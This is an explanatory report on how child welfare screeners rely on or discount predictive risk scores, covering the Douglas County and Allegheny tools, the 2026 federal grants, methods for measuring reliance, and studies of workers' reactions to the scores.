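# Over-reliance on and aversion to decision-support software among child welfare workers

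## How child abuse reports are screened and what the software adds

Child welfare agencies are public bodies that take reports of child abuse and neglect, decide which reports to investigate and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to remove a child from home. In the United States, they are state, county and tribal offices, often called Child Protective Services. More than seven million children a year come into contact with these offices through a report, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026).

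Some agencies now give workers decision-support software, which produces a score, a recommendation, a summary or a draft but leaves the decision to the worker. Following the software when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Researchers call the rejection algorithm aversion when it comes from preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. The harm from either mistake depends on what the worker already knows when the score appears and on what the score measures.

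### From the hotline to the courtroom

A referral is a report to the agency that somebody may be abusing or neglecting a child. It usually starts with a call to a hotline from a teacher, police officer, health worker or relative. The agency then either screens the referral in, which means it will investigate, or screens it out and takes no further action.

Who makes that decision varies by place, because states set the broad policy and leave local offices much discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, a call worker decides, and a supervisor has to approve some of the screen-outs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the worker has the caller's account and administrative records on the children and adults in the referral. The records contain hundreds of data elements, far more than a person can weigh systematically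 between calls, and the county introduced its risk score to condense them.

Douglas County, Colorado, in the Denver area, gives the screening decision to a group of caseworkers called a RED team, for "read, evaluate, and direct". Eiermann and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 41 RED team meetings, covering 207 referrals. The county recorded the meetings soon after it introduced its own tool and before they moved online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The team first reviews the family's history, including earlier child welfare contact and the parents' criminal justice record, then reads the new report and discusses it. On average, the team spent about 12 minutes on a referral, including roughly 3 on the history, 4.5 on the report and just under 3 on the first discussion. Total times ranged from 1 to 40 minutes.

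The referrals decided quickly mostly involved families with no record, where the allegation concerned only the past or fell clearly below the threshold for action. Most referrals were less clear. Callers often leave out key facts or never knew them. A parent going through a divorce may have reasons of their own for accusing the other parent. When a family has a long file, the team has difficulty telling which parts are relevant to the current allegation. The threshold is also partly a matter of judgement, because caseworkers have wide discretion to decide which hardships warrant an investigation.

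If the agency screens the referral in, a caseworker visits the home, sees the child and talks to the parents and to other people who know the family. The caseworker and a supervisor then judge whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether the child is safe for now. Most investigations end with the child still at home, sometimes with an offer of services. If the agency thinks the child cannot stay, it asks a judge to order the child's removal. In an emergency, the child may be removed first, and a court reviews the removal within days. State law sets the details, including who may take a child into emergency custody.

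Screeners decide with less information than anyone who handles the case later, and none of them has seen the child. If they screen in a report needlessly, the family goes through an intrusive investigation, but the agency has a record that the caseworker found nothing. A mistaken decision to screen out a report is harder to detect because nobody visits the family, and the agency may learn of the mistake only when somebody calls again or the child gets hurt.

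### Checklists, actuarial tools, predictive models and writing tools

Agencies structured this decision long before they had machine learning. The simplest aid is a checklist of questions that a group of experts agreed a screener should ask. Such a list makes workers more likely to ask the same questions, but experts can agree on one without testing whether the answers predict anything.

An actuarial tool is also a questionnaire and can look like a consensus-based one on paper, but its items are chosen from data. Its designers went through past cases, found which facts about a family tended to precede a later report or injury, and gave each of those facts a weight. The worker ticks the answers, adds up the points and reads off a risk level. The best-known example in child welfare is the family risk assessment in Structured Decision Making, a set of tools that many US agencies use. Other parts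 of the set, such as the criteria for accepting a referral, rest mainly on expert agreement. Eiermann and colleagues call the structured process that Douglas County's teams follow "consensus-based", so the brand name alone is not enough to identify which kind of tool a worker is using.

With a predictive risk model, a computer pulls records that public agencies already hold and uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely some future event is. Workers no longer fill in the answers, so they can't go back and soften one if they dislike the result, as they can with a questionnaire. They can only accept the model's score or disagree with it.

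AI writing tools are language models that summarise a file, draft a case note or answer a question in prose. They don't necessarily estimate risk.

*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), a funding notice from the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), refers to growing evidence that many manual risk assessment tools have "poor predictive power". It also describes professional judgement as critical but prone to error when workers use it alone, particularly in agencies with high turnover and large caseloads. ACF was arguing for funding predictive analytics and gave no figures with its claim about manual tools, so the notice is better evidence of where policy is heading than of how any particular questionnaire performs.

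### What a Douglas County worker sees

Douglas County built its predictive risk model, the Douglas County Decision Aide, with the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The left of the screen shows a score from 1 to 20, with a dial marking its place in the range. The middle shows a chart of the predicted rate of removal at each score, with the current child's score highlighted. The worker does not get a list of reasons for the score.

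The score comes from 460 predictors, which the developers took from the state's child welfare information system and from records of eligibility for public benefits. They combined the predictors with a lasso regression, which gives each predictor a weight, keeping the prediction error small while penalizing the total size of the weights. This shrinks the weights of less useful predictors towards zero, and many predictors drop out. The model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within 24 months of the referral. The 20 scores are ventiles, bands that divide children in order of predicted risk.

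The chance of removal does not rise evenly with the score. In the version that Eiermann and colleagues studied, children with scores of 1 to 8 had a chance of removal under 5 percent, and children with the top score of 20 had a chance of 35 percent. A worker who takes a score of 10 to mean "half way to removal" will misread it badly.

All RED team members attended a mandatory three-hour training session. The trainers told them that the score was based on historical data, did not take the current referral into account, and did not require any particular action. The county also required teams to discuss the referral and reach a first assessment before opening the score and factoring it into the final decision. This order gives some protection against a team simply adopting the score, but it also means that the team always has a view before seeing it.

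When the tool launched, the county ran the model once a day, at the close of business, and did not go back to score referrals that came in after 5 pm, so the team had no score for some of them. The team could also see the parents' criminal justice history, which the model did not use, though team members sometimes assumed it did. The county has since updated the tool.

### Why predicted removal is not present danger

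In Douglas County, a score of 20 meant that about 35 in every 100 such children would be removed from home within two years. Most would not be, even though the score looks alarming.

The 35 percent is a rate of removal by an agency and a court, not a probability of harm. The model's developers used removal because administrative systems record it reliably. But some children whom a parent injures never enter foster care, because nobody finds out or a grandmother takes them in first, and some children enter it because a parent has gone to prison. The rate also changes with policy. Screen-in rates in Douglas County fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, as the agency worked to address the over-reporting of families of colour, and fewer investigations could well lead to fewer removals without any change in how parents treat their children. The developers also fitted the model to records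 from the Denver metropolitan area excluding Douglas County, so its weights reflect what neighbouring agencies did with families.

The caller describes what is happening this week, while the model's forecast covers two years. Because the model uses only historical records, nothing the caller says can change the score. A toddler with a fresh burn and no file may get a very low score, and a trivial complaint about a family with a thick file may get a very high one, even when the model is working correctly. The score gives screeners information about long-term risk that they would struggle to extract from the records themselves, but it doesn't include what the call reveals about immediate danger.

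De-Arteaga and colleagues make much the same point about Allegheny County. The risk the tool assesses is one factor in the decision, alongside the content of the call, any recent investigation and the resources available, and nobody expects workers to follow the score every time. This makes disagreement hard to interpret. A worker who screens out a referral with a score of 19 may distrust the model, or may believe the forecast and still see no reason to send somebody to the house today.

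### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County began using its tool in August 2016. The first version used a wider range of data than Douglas County's. For everyone associated with the referral, it drew on demographics, past child welfare contact, public welfare records, adult and juvenile criminal justice records, and behavioural health records. The developers trained it on the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. It was intended for calls where the caller's information was insufficient or inconclusive. Workers saw a score for 92.5 percent of referrals in the period De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed, because the county withheld the score where there was too little data.

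That first version made two predictions for each child. One model estimated the probability that the child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the probability of a new referral (another call to the hotline about the same child). The system converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score across both models and all the children.

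If two children in a referral have placement scores of 7 and 11 and re-referral scores of 16 and 9, the worker sees only the maximum, 16. She cannot tell which child it belongs to, or that it predicts another call rather than a removal. Larger families also tend to score higher because the maximum is taken over more scores. The county's rule that a supervisor must approve certain screen-outs applied only to placement scores of 18 or above, so a referral could show a 19 for re-referral and still fall outside the rule.

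The county later replaced this model with a second version, in use since late 2018, which dropped the re-referral prediction and scores only the risk of placement. A score of 17 from 2017 therefore measures something different from a 17 from 2020, and a finding about how workers treated scores from one version may not hold for the other.

### One referral, several kinds of mistake

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the terms. A school nurse calls about a six-year-old boy who has worn the same clothes for three days and falls asleep in class. He has told her that he can't wake his mother in the mornings. The family moved from another state in the spring, so the county has almost no records on them, and the model returns a score of 2. In fact, the mother is using opioids, and there is also a baby in the flat.

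The screener was inclined to investigate, but she sees the 2 and screens the referral out. This is over-reliance, because she followed the software when it was wrong. It reflects automation bias, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as following a tool's recommendation because the person did not notice or consider available information that would show it to be mistaken. They call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the system raised no flag, as here, and an error of commission when someone acts on a mistaken flag. The screener would make an error of commission if a high score led her to investigate a family even though the nurse had already given an innocent explanation.

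In another version of the case, the family has lived in the county for ten years, an older sister went into foster care twice, and the score is 19. The nurse mentions only the clothes, and the danger at home is the same as before. If the screener drops the referral this time, that is under-reliance, whatever her reason. She may have been in a hurry, misread the scale, or thought the sister's history too old to matter. It is algorithm aversion only if she discounted the score because it came from an algorithm, and would have acted on the same warning from a colleague whose record was no better than the model's. De-Arteaga and colleagues also use the term more narrowly, for the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

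A worker who relied on the software appropriately would investigate in both versions of the story, overriding the score of 2 and agreeing with the score of 19. Following the software more or less often does not by itself make a worker's reliance more appropriate.

The story gives the truth about the mother, which nobody at the screening meeting knows. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnostic tasks, such as flying an aircraft or reading a medical case, where a person could in principle find out the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, where every forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. Screening involves both. Whether the boy is in danger now is a diagnostic question, and whether he will be in foster care in two years is a forecast. A single case cannot show that the forecast score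 was wrong, because by the model's own figures 65 in 100 children who score 20 will stay at home.

### Adoption and the 2026 federal grants

It is hard to say how many agencies use predictive risk models. Eiermann and colleagues write that child protection offices in many US counties use such technologies, including most major metropolitan areas. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that only a handful of child welfare agencies have adopted them. Neither source gives a count. The gap may arise partly because one refers to counties and the other to agencies, or because they define the technology differently.

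Federal policy clearly favors wider use of predictive analytics. ACF held a roundtable on the subject in December 2024 and published an issue brief in March 2025, and an executive order on foster care then directed it to expand states' use of such tools. On May 28, 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots. It said it hopes the models will identify low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert from the system, as well as high-risk cases that need immediate attention. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reported that critics object to the tools because of concerns about surveillance and bias.

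The funding notice provided for ten three-year awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, open only to state, territorial and tribal agencies. The tools in Douglas and Allegheny are county tools, and ACF's head, Alex Adams, said he wanted to take what counties had tested to the state level. Even the largest award is modest for that purpose, at $200,000 a year for a whole state. But Adams also told StateScoop that any state can already claim a 50 percent federal match on certain costs without waiting for another round of grants.

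The notice lists hotline intake first among the uses of particular interest, followed by systems to flag high-risk cases during investigations. Staff workloads and the matching of children with foster families appear lower on the list. Applicants had to explain how they would recalibrate their models and set risk thresholds, with opportunities for "clinical overrides". One of the programme's objectives is workforce "adoption and utilization". The notice also calls for agencies to coordinate the tools with professional judgement, but an agency could greatly increase utilization without its workers getting any better at telling right scores from wrong ones.

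ACF received 21 applications from 20 jurisdictions. The federal page *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (OFA Peer TA, August 13, 2026) lists the winners: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Adams described all the funded projects as "decision support, not decision making". Some will help triage hotline calls, and others concern foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork.

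Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes one of the broader plans, which is to build a statewide platform that will inform decisions on intervention, placement, reunification and services. The state intends to develop and maintain the platform itself, without an outside vendor or a proprietary system.

Indiana's project has turned out narrower than its first announcement suggested. Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), a press release of August 17, described its aims in general terms, as quicker and better-informed decisions about a family's needs. The pilot began on September 30. On December 1, Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned article on a local news site, described an algorithm that would match children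 in foster care with compatible foster families. The plan does not involve screening referrals. It responds to a shortage of foster homes, which left 228 children staying in an agency office for longer than 23 hours in 2025, according to the department's data. The department's chief of staff, Harmony Gist, expects the project to use AI in some form, although internal confidentiality policies currently limit this. She said that staff would review the matches and override any they thought unsuitable.

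## How over-reliance and aversion are measured

A screener can agree with the software without relying on it. If she investigates nine in ten of the referrals with high scores, she might have investigated the same families without the software. The model draws on official records, many of which she can read herself. If a parent's earlier case raises the score and also worries the screener, the two will agree even if she never looks at the score. Some agreement also comes from chance. If a worker and a program each picked 60 percent of referrals at random, they would agree on 52 percent, because both would pick 36 percent and both would leave out 16 percent.

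Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the advice. They argue that this measure cannot distinguish people who used the advice from people who had already reached the same answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that someone adopts the software's recommendation when it differs from their own, and leave it undefined when the two agree from the start.

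To measure that, researchers need to know what the worker thought before she saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision, saw the advice and then made a final decision. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and they also use it to study how people take advice from each other.

### A worked example with 60 disagreements

Take an invented worker who decides whether to investigate each referral before she sees the software's recommendation. She and the software disagree on 60 referrals. There are only two options, so one of them must be right each time. The software is right on 35 referrals and the worker on 25. She then makes her final decisions:

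| | Worker switches | Worker keeps her decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Software wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Three rates describe what she did:

- Switch rate = disagreements where she adopts the advice / all initial disagreements = 24/60 = 40 percent
- Over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 10/25 = 40 percent
- Under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 21/35 = 60 percent

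The software's advice raises her correct decisions from 25 to 29, because she gains 14 by switching to right advice and loses 10 by switching to wrong advice. If she had followed the advice on all of these referrals, she would have been right 35 times.

She also switched at the same rate, 40 percent, whether the software was right or wrong. A worker who switched on a random 40 percent of the disagreements would, on average, have reached the same 29. But with only 25 pieces of wrong advice, a 95 percent confidence interval for her over-reliance runs from about 23 to 59 percent, so she may have had some skill that this sample is too small to show.

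Guo and colleagues offer a way to explain her mistakes. They distinguish between the loss from following software too often or too seldom and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. If the files had contained enough information to show who was right every time, she could have made all 24 of her switches on referrals where the software was right. She would then have made 49 correct decisions. So 20 of her 31 mistakes come from switching on the wrong referrals, and 11 come from switching too seldom.

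If instead nothing in the files hinted at who was right, the best policy would be to follow the software every time and get 35, and her whole shortfall of six would come from switching too rarely. The three rates are the same in both situations, but in the first she needs training in telling good advice from bad, and in the second she needs to know that the software is right more often than she is.

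All these totals give a needless investigation and a missed child equal weight. Guo and colleagues' method can weight different mistakes differently, but somebody has to choose the weights.

Researchers also disagree about which referrals to count. Suppose the worker and the software agreed from the start on another 140 referrals, and were right on 120 and wrong on 20. If she keeps all those decisions and researchers include them, her over-reliance rises to 30 out of 45, or 67 percent, and her under-reliance falls to 21 out of 155, or 14 percent. Her apparent problem changes from relying on the software too little to relying on it too much. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that counted all advice this way and ten that used measures limited to initial disagreements.

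*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where a person's initial judgement already agreed with the software's advice, because researchers can't tell which of the two the person relied on. This is sound for measuring influence, but it misses one way the software can do harm. A low risk score that matches a screener's mistaken hunch may stop her from asking the caller another question, and the measure would not capture this because she never changed her answer.

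### Weight of advice

The switch rate suits a yes-or-no decision. Where people give a number, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

A worker might first estimate a child's chance of removal at 10 percent, then raise it to 20 percent after seeing the software's estimate of 35 percent. Her weight of advice is (20 − 10) / (35 − 10), or 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software's estimate and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

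The first estimate is essential here too. A worker whose final answer is 34 percent, close to the software's 35, has a weight of advice of 0.96 if she started at 10 but only 0.5 if she started at 33. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. Someone who starts at 34 and ends at 37, for example, gets a weight of 3.

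*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it was poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested the advice was good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a mean weight of advice of about 0.54, or 54 percent, among general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk.

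Averages like these can mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that someone who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it completely the other 30 percent gives it a mean weight of 0.3, although they never compromise between the advice and their own judgement. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen, and most did compromise. An agency would want to know which pattern its workers follow, because a worker who gives every score a little weight needs different help from one who ignores most scores and follows the rest.

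The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice was wise. Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as rational because averaging independent, well-intentioned estimates usually improves accuracy. But a screener's estimate and a model's score are not independent if both come from the same file.

A low weight on an algorithm's advice does not by itself show algorithm aversion. Love and colleagues report that judge-advisor studies typically find a mean weight of about 0.3, and many of those studies used human advisors. To show aversion, researchers have to compare the weight people give an algorithm's advice with the weight they give equally good advice from a person. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes earlier work in which people who knew nothing about the quality of predictions followed them more when they seemed to come from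 an algorithm.

### Why agencies rarely have these numbers

The first obstacle to measuring reliance in agencies is that they usually record the screener's final decision but not her judgment before she saw the score. She may not have formed one. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of ChatGPT conversations, notes that people outside the laboratory may consult AI as their first source of information. A screener who opens the score along with the file is in much the same position. Douglas County requires teams to reach a first assessment before opening the score, which is closer to the experimental design, but that assessment is the group's, and a member may have disagreed without saying so.

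An agency could start asking each worker for a decision before she sees the score, but asking may change how she uses the score. In the longer version of their Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues list this practice among the remedies researchers have tried for over-reliance and under-reliance, with mixed results.

Agencies also seldom know which decision was right. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain the difficulty in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, using 83,311 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014. Their data showed whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days only if the county had screened the call in. In this selective labels problem, a human decision determines which outcomes researchers see. A model trained only on investigated calls estimates the chance of placement among families whom workers chose to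 investigate, which may differ from the chance among all families.

Nobody visits after a referral is screened out, so the mistakes that go undetected are mostly those that leave a child in danger. These can come from over-reliance, when a screener follows a low score that was wrong, or from under-reliance, when she dismisses a high score that was right. According to figures in *Sibyl* (2021), a study of a tool for child welfare screeners, agencies screened in 56 percent of referrals, so the other 44 percent had no investigation that could test the decision.

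De-Arteaga and her co-authors proposed filling part of this gap by trusting workers where they are consistent. If workers almost never investigate a certain kind of call, the method assumes they are right and records the outcome as negative. In the Allegheny data, this made little difference to the model's measured performance, because few screen-outs were that predictable. If workers consistently dismissed a kind of call out of prejudice, the method would also treat those decisions as correct. The researchers left that risk for later work.

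Even when researchers can see an outcome, the agency's decision may have changed it. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, consider whether there will be another call about a child within six months. The child has one possible outcome if the agency investigates and another if it doesn't, and researchers can observe only one of them. If a high score leads to a visit, the visit leads to help, and nobody calls again, the score looks like a false alarm in the records, although the warning may have been correct. When the outcome is removal, a false alarm can instead look like a correct warning, because an investigation may lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

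Coston and colleagues instead estimate the risk each child would have faced without an investigation, using similar referrals that workers screened out. This assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They consider the assumption plausible for child welfare but acknowledge that nobody can test it. For instance, a caller's tone of voice might sway a screener but not be recorded in the database.

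The worked example also assumed that decisions were judged by whether the child needed an investigation. Agencies usually have to use removal from the home or a new referral instead. A worker who overrides a low score, investigates and finds a hungry child has made a good decision, but if the family gets food and the child stays home, an agency that judges decisions by removals will count it as a mistake.

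Overrides are also hard to count when the software gives a score from 1 to 20 instead of a yes-or-no recommendation. Someone has to choose the score at which the software counts as recommending an investigation. Screening out a referral that scored 16 is an override if that threshold is 15, but compliance if it is 18.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have used several designs to get round these obstacles:

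| Design | First judgement | Evidence on who was right | Real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | From memory | Worker's own account | Yes, recalled |
| Vignettes | Yes, if researchers ask | Set by the researchers or taken from closed cases | No |
| Meeting transcripts | Whatever people say aloud | Only with later case records | Yes |
| Administrative records | Usually missing | Partial, because of selective labels | Yes |
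| Accidental variation | Usually missing | Depends on the accident | Yes |
| Randomised trials | Not required | Average outcomes in each group | Yes |

Interviews are good for finding out why workers ignore a score, including reasons that databases don't record, but they are poor evidence of how often workers ignore one. Love and colleagues describe experiments in which people's stated trust in a decision aid differed substantially from their use of it.

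A vignette is a written case that researchers ask workers to decide. Researchers can give the family a score of 4 for some workers and 17 for others, ask for decisions before and after showing the score, or attribute the same score to a colleague instead of the software. Vignettes allow all the measures above, but they are less realistic because no child gets hurt if the worker is wrong. Another problem in the wider experimental literature is that 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used laypeople.

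Experiments can also test whether people know when to use the software. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, gave students visual tasks with an aid that was right 70 percent of the time. Without help, the typical participant was right about 95 percent of the time on the easier images and about 52 percent on the harder ones. The best strategy was therefore to ignore the aid on the easy images and use it on the hard ones, but a screener's referrals don't divide so clearly into easy and hard. Two of the experiments also included blocks of images without the aid, so the researchers could see how much it changed people's answers.

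Transcripts of real meetings record the team's arguments before and after it opens the score. But if nobody mentions the score, a transcript can't show whether the team ignored it or followed it without discussion. Administrative records cover far more decisions and can show whether decisions moved closer to the scores after an agency introduced a tool. However, staff, policies and the mix of calls may have changed at the same time, and counting how often decisions match scores doesn't show whether the scores influenced workers or workers would have made the same decisions anyway.

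Accidents sometimes allow comparisons that ordinary records don't. In Allegheny County, a fault caused some displayed scores to differ from the ones the model should have produced, so researchers could examine whether workers treated the faulty scores differently. This comparison is most convincing if the fault was unrelated to what else the workers knew about the family. Even the corrected score may be wrong about the child. In Douglas County, scores were missing for referrals after 5 pm, which might allow another comparison, but evening calls may differ from those that teachers make during the day.

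In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which referrals get a visible score. The two groups of families should then be similar on average, so a difference in later harm is evidence of the tool's effect. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compares harm among children whom workers screened out with and without the tool. This tests whether the tool helped workers choose which families to leave alone, and researchers don't have to establish the right answer for each child. A trial can still leave workers' behaviour unclear. If screening rates stay the same, workers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it to investigate some families they would have missed and to screen out an equal number they would have visited.

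## Why workers discount scores that contradict their own judgement

In the Douglas County trial, the county randomly assigned RED teams to meet with or without access to the score and agreed to film the meetings, so researchers could hear what workers said when a score contradicted them. Eiermann and colleagues got 52 recordings, but 11 had not saved properly. The other 41 covered 207 referrals. Only some of these had a visible score, and the researchers don't report how many. Teams with access opened the score after their first discussion, so the transcripts usually show what they thought before seeing it.

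The researchers told speakers apart by clues such as clothing and could not match them from one meeting to the next. A few outspoken sceptics may therefore account for many of the doubts. Workers also knew that researchers would watch them but didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out.

### Agreement, middle scores and contradiction

When the score agreed with the team's decision, workers said that it made sense or sounded about right, and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. But the model does not use the current report, whether or not the workers agree with its score. If a family has no file and the team has already decided to screen the referral out, a score of 1 adds very little, because it mostly reflects the lack of records. Workers who take it as support may feel surer of their decision without having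 learned anything about the child.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated workers. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8, which they thought matched their own uncertainty. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless.

A score of 8 meant a chance of removal below 5 percent, so it was not neutral. The team seems to have read it as a position slightly below the middle of the scale, although the same screen showed a chart of removal rates. Workers discussed the scores but never the percentages, and no team agreed on a removal rate above which it would lean towards investigating. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers either overlooked the rates or saw little meaning in them, since the rates differed only moderately in the middle of the range.

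Workers talked most about scores that surprised them. They often guessed the score before hearing it, and expected families with long histories to score high. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. The worker asked whether the family had a history, heard that it was not too bad, and decided to stick with 8. Most teams similarly looked for a reason the score might be wrong and seldom reopened the case.

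### The explanations workers gave

Several workers thought the model relied too heavily on the past. In one referral, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. A worker said the team would investigate regardless of the score, and guessed that it would have been a 1 without the parents' criminal records, because the model had no information about the injury. In another, a divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking and drug use. A worker thought the score was low because the only thing on record was a drink-driving charge. Workers also used the past to dismiss high scores. One team screened out a referral that scored 19 because the concerns about substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them.

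These workers knew the model had no information about the injury or the divorce, but they mistakenly thought it used criminal records.

Other workers suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as alcohol abuse or allegations of sexual abuse. Workers paid little attention to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for instance if the parent drove the child while drunk. One report alleged that the parents abused alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks, and the team thought that the alcohol had inflated the score. The model didn't use the report, so the new allegation can't have raised the score. Earlier records of drinking might have raised it, but the screen didn't show the reasons for the score, so the team couldn't check.

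Workers also said the model lacked context. In one case, they thought it had counted old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was living temporarily with a step-parent and not staying overnight with the biological parent. They justified four decisions to screen out by saying the family already had a social worker or the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. Colorado's rules let workers add a new concern to an open assessment instead of starting another.

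An open assessment is a good reason not to start a second one, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The same confusion arose over a boy with a score of 19, whose referral alleged physical neglect and poor supervision. A worker called the score inflated because the boy did not seem malnourished, had small pieces of soap to wash with, and had eventually got home from school. These facts are relevant to whether the report warranted a visit, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the boy would be in foster care in two years.

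### Two changed decisions and a regression

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which the score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider lacerations that might have come from scratching, because, according to the report, abuse could not be ruled out. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with the decision, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose a single investigation covering both.

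In both cases, a high score made the team more cautious. The researchers report no case in which a low score led a team to drop a referral it had meant to investigate. In another meeting, workers worried that the score might lead a supervisor to overturn their decision to screen out a referral, so the score could matter to them even when they did not believe it.

The switch rate counts only cases in which the score and the team disagreed. Dividing the two changed decisions by all 207 referrals gives 1 percent, which understates the rate, because many of those referrals had no visible score and many scores agreed with the team or fell in the middle. The actual number of disagreements is unknown. If there had been 25, for example, the rate would be 8 percent, which is still low.

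The researchers also ran a logistic regression to test whether referrals with higher scores were more likely to be screened in. The coefficient, which is the change in the log-odds of screening in for each extra point, was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72, 95 percent confidence interval about −0.10 to 0.06). The odds are the probability of screening in divided by the probability of screening out.

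That interval includes effects large enough to matter to an agency. Suppose workers investigate 40 percent of referrals with a score of 5. At the upper end of the interval, they would investigate about 55 percent of those with a score of 15, and at the lower end about 20 percent. The study found no clear association, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

Eiermann and colleagues also do not say how many referrals the regression included, or whether it included any whose score the team never saw. If it did, the result mixes decisions that the score could have influenced with decisions that it could not.

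The researchers treat the result as confirming that scores seldom led workers to reconsider. A regression of decisions on scores can't establish that by itself, because workers may agree with a score without relying on it. The rule on open assessments could also hide the scores' influence, because families with long histories tend to score high and may be more likely to already have an open case. A better test would compare the association in teams that saw the scores with that in teams that did not. The transcripts are stronger evidence, because they show workers seeing a contrary score and explaining why they would not change their minds.

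### Practitioners who said they ignored the tool

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four anonymised sites about three tools, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. One tool applied fixed rules to data, and the other two used machine learning. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases. Practitioners at two of the sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so their answers were partly predictions of their own behaviour.

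Snow classified five of the 13 practitioners, more than a third, as ignoring the tool. Nine combined its output with their own judgement, a practice she calls "artificing", and one deferred to it. These figures add up to 15 because two people fitted two categories. The practitioner who deferred said she would investigate a child with five warning flags although her own dealings with the child had given her no cause for concern, but Snow thinks this may have been caution about risk rather than deference. No one said they would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

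Five out of 13 is a poor estimate of how common the behaviour is. The tools' designers arranged the interviews, and many local authorities were reluctant to take part because of press scrutiny. The study is more useful for comparing people who ignored a tool with people who used it.

Workers who ignored the tool often misunderstood it. Some thought it relied on fixed historical data, when its data were regularly updated. Some thought it could not take account of qualitative information, although both machine learning tools used case notes. One objected that it might not be "100% accurate every time", a standard no social worker could meet. But workers who have decided to ignore a tool have little reason to learn how it works, so poor understanding may be a result of ignoring it as well as a cause.

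Other doubts came from experience. The rule-based tool often had out-of-date information. One practitioner visited a school about a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. The practitioner had complained repeatedly about the data, saw no improvement and stopped paying attention to the tool. A colleague also knew that its data were old, but her managers had invited her to join a pilot to improve them. Her doubts changed how she used the tool, but she did not abandon it. She used it to choose which children to discuss, then gave partner organisations two weeks to collect current information.

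Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) found broader opposition in *Reimagining AI in Social Work*. They interviewed 13 people in the UK in February and March 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and all 13 opposed using algorithmic decision systems in social work. Only five were frontline workers, and four of those had little experience of AI in their jobs. The other eight worked in policy, management or universities. The British Association of Social Workers helped to recruit everyone, nine through its head of policy and research and four through an advertisement, so their agreement doesn't show that the whole profession is opposed.

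Some interviewees believed only people should make such serious decisions. Others said data could not capture what a social worker senses on entering a home, or how a family's culture affects its choices about care. One frontline worker thought the software was aimed at the wrong problem, because social workers already make the big decisions jointly with managers, health staff and the police, and the small everyday decisions are harder.

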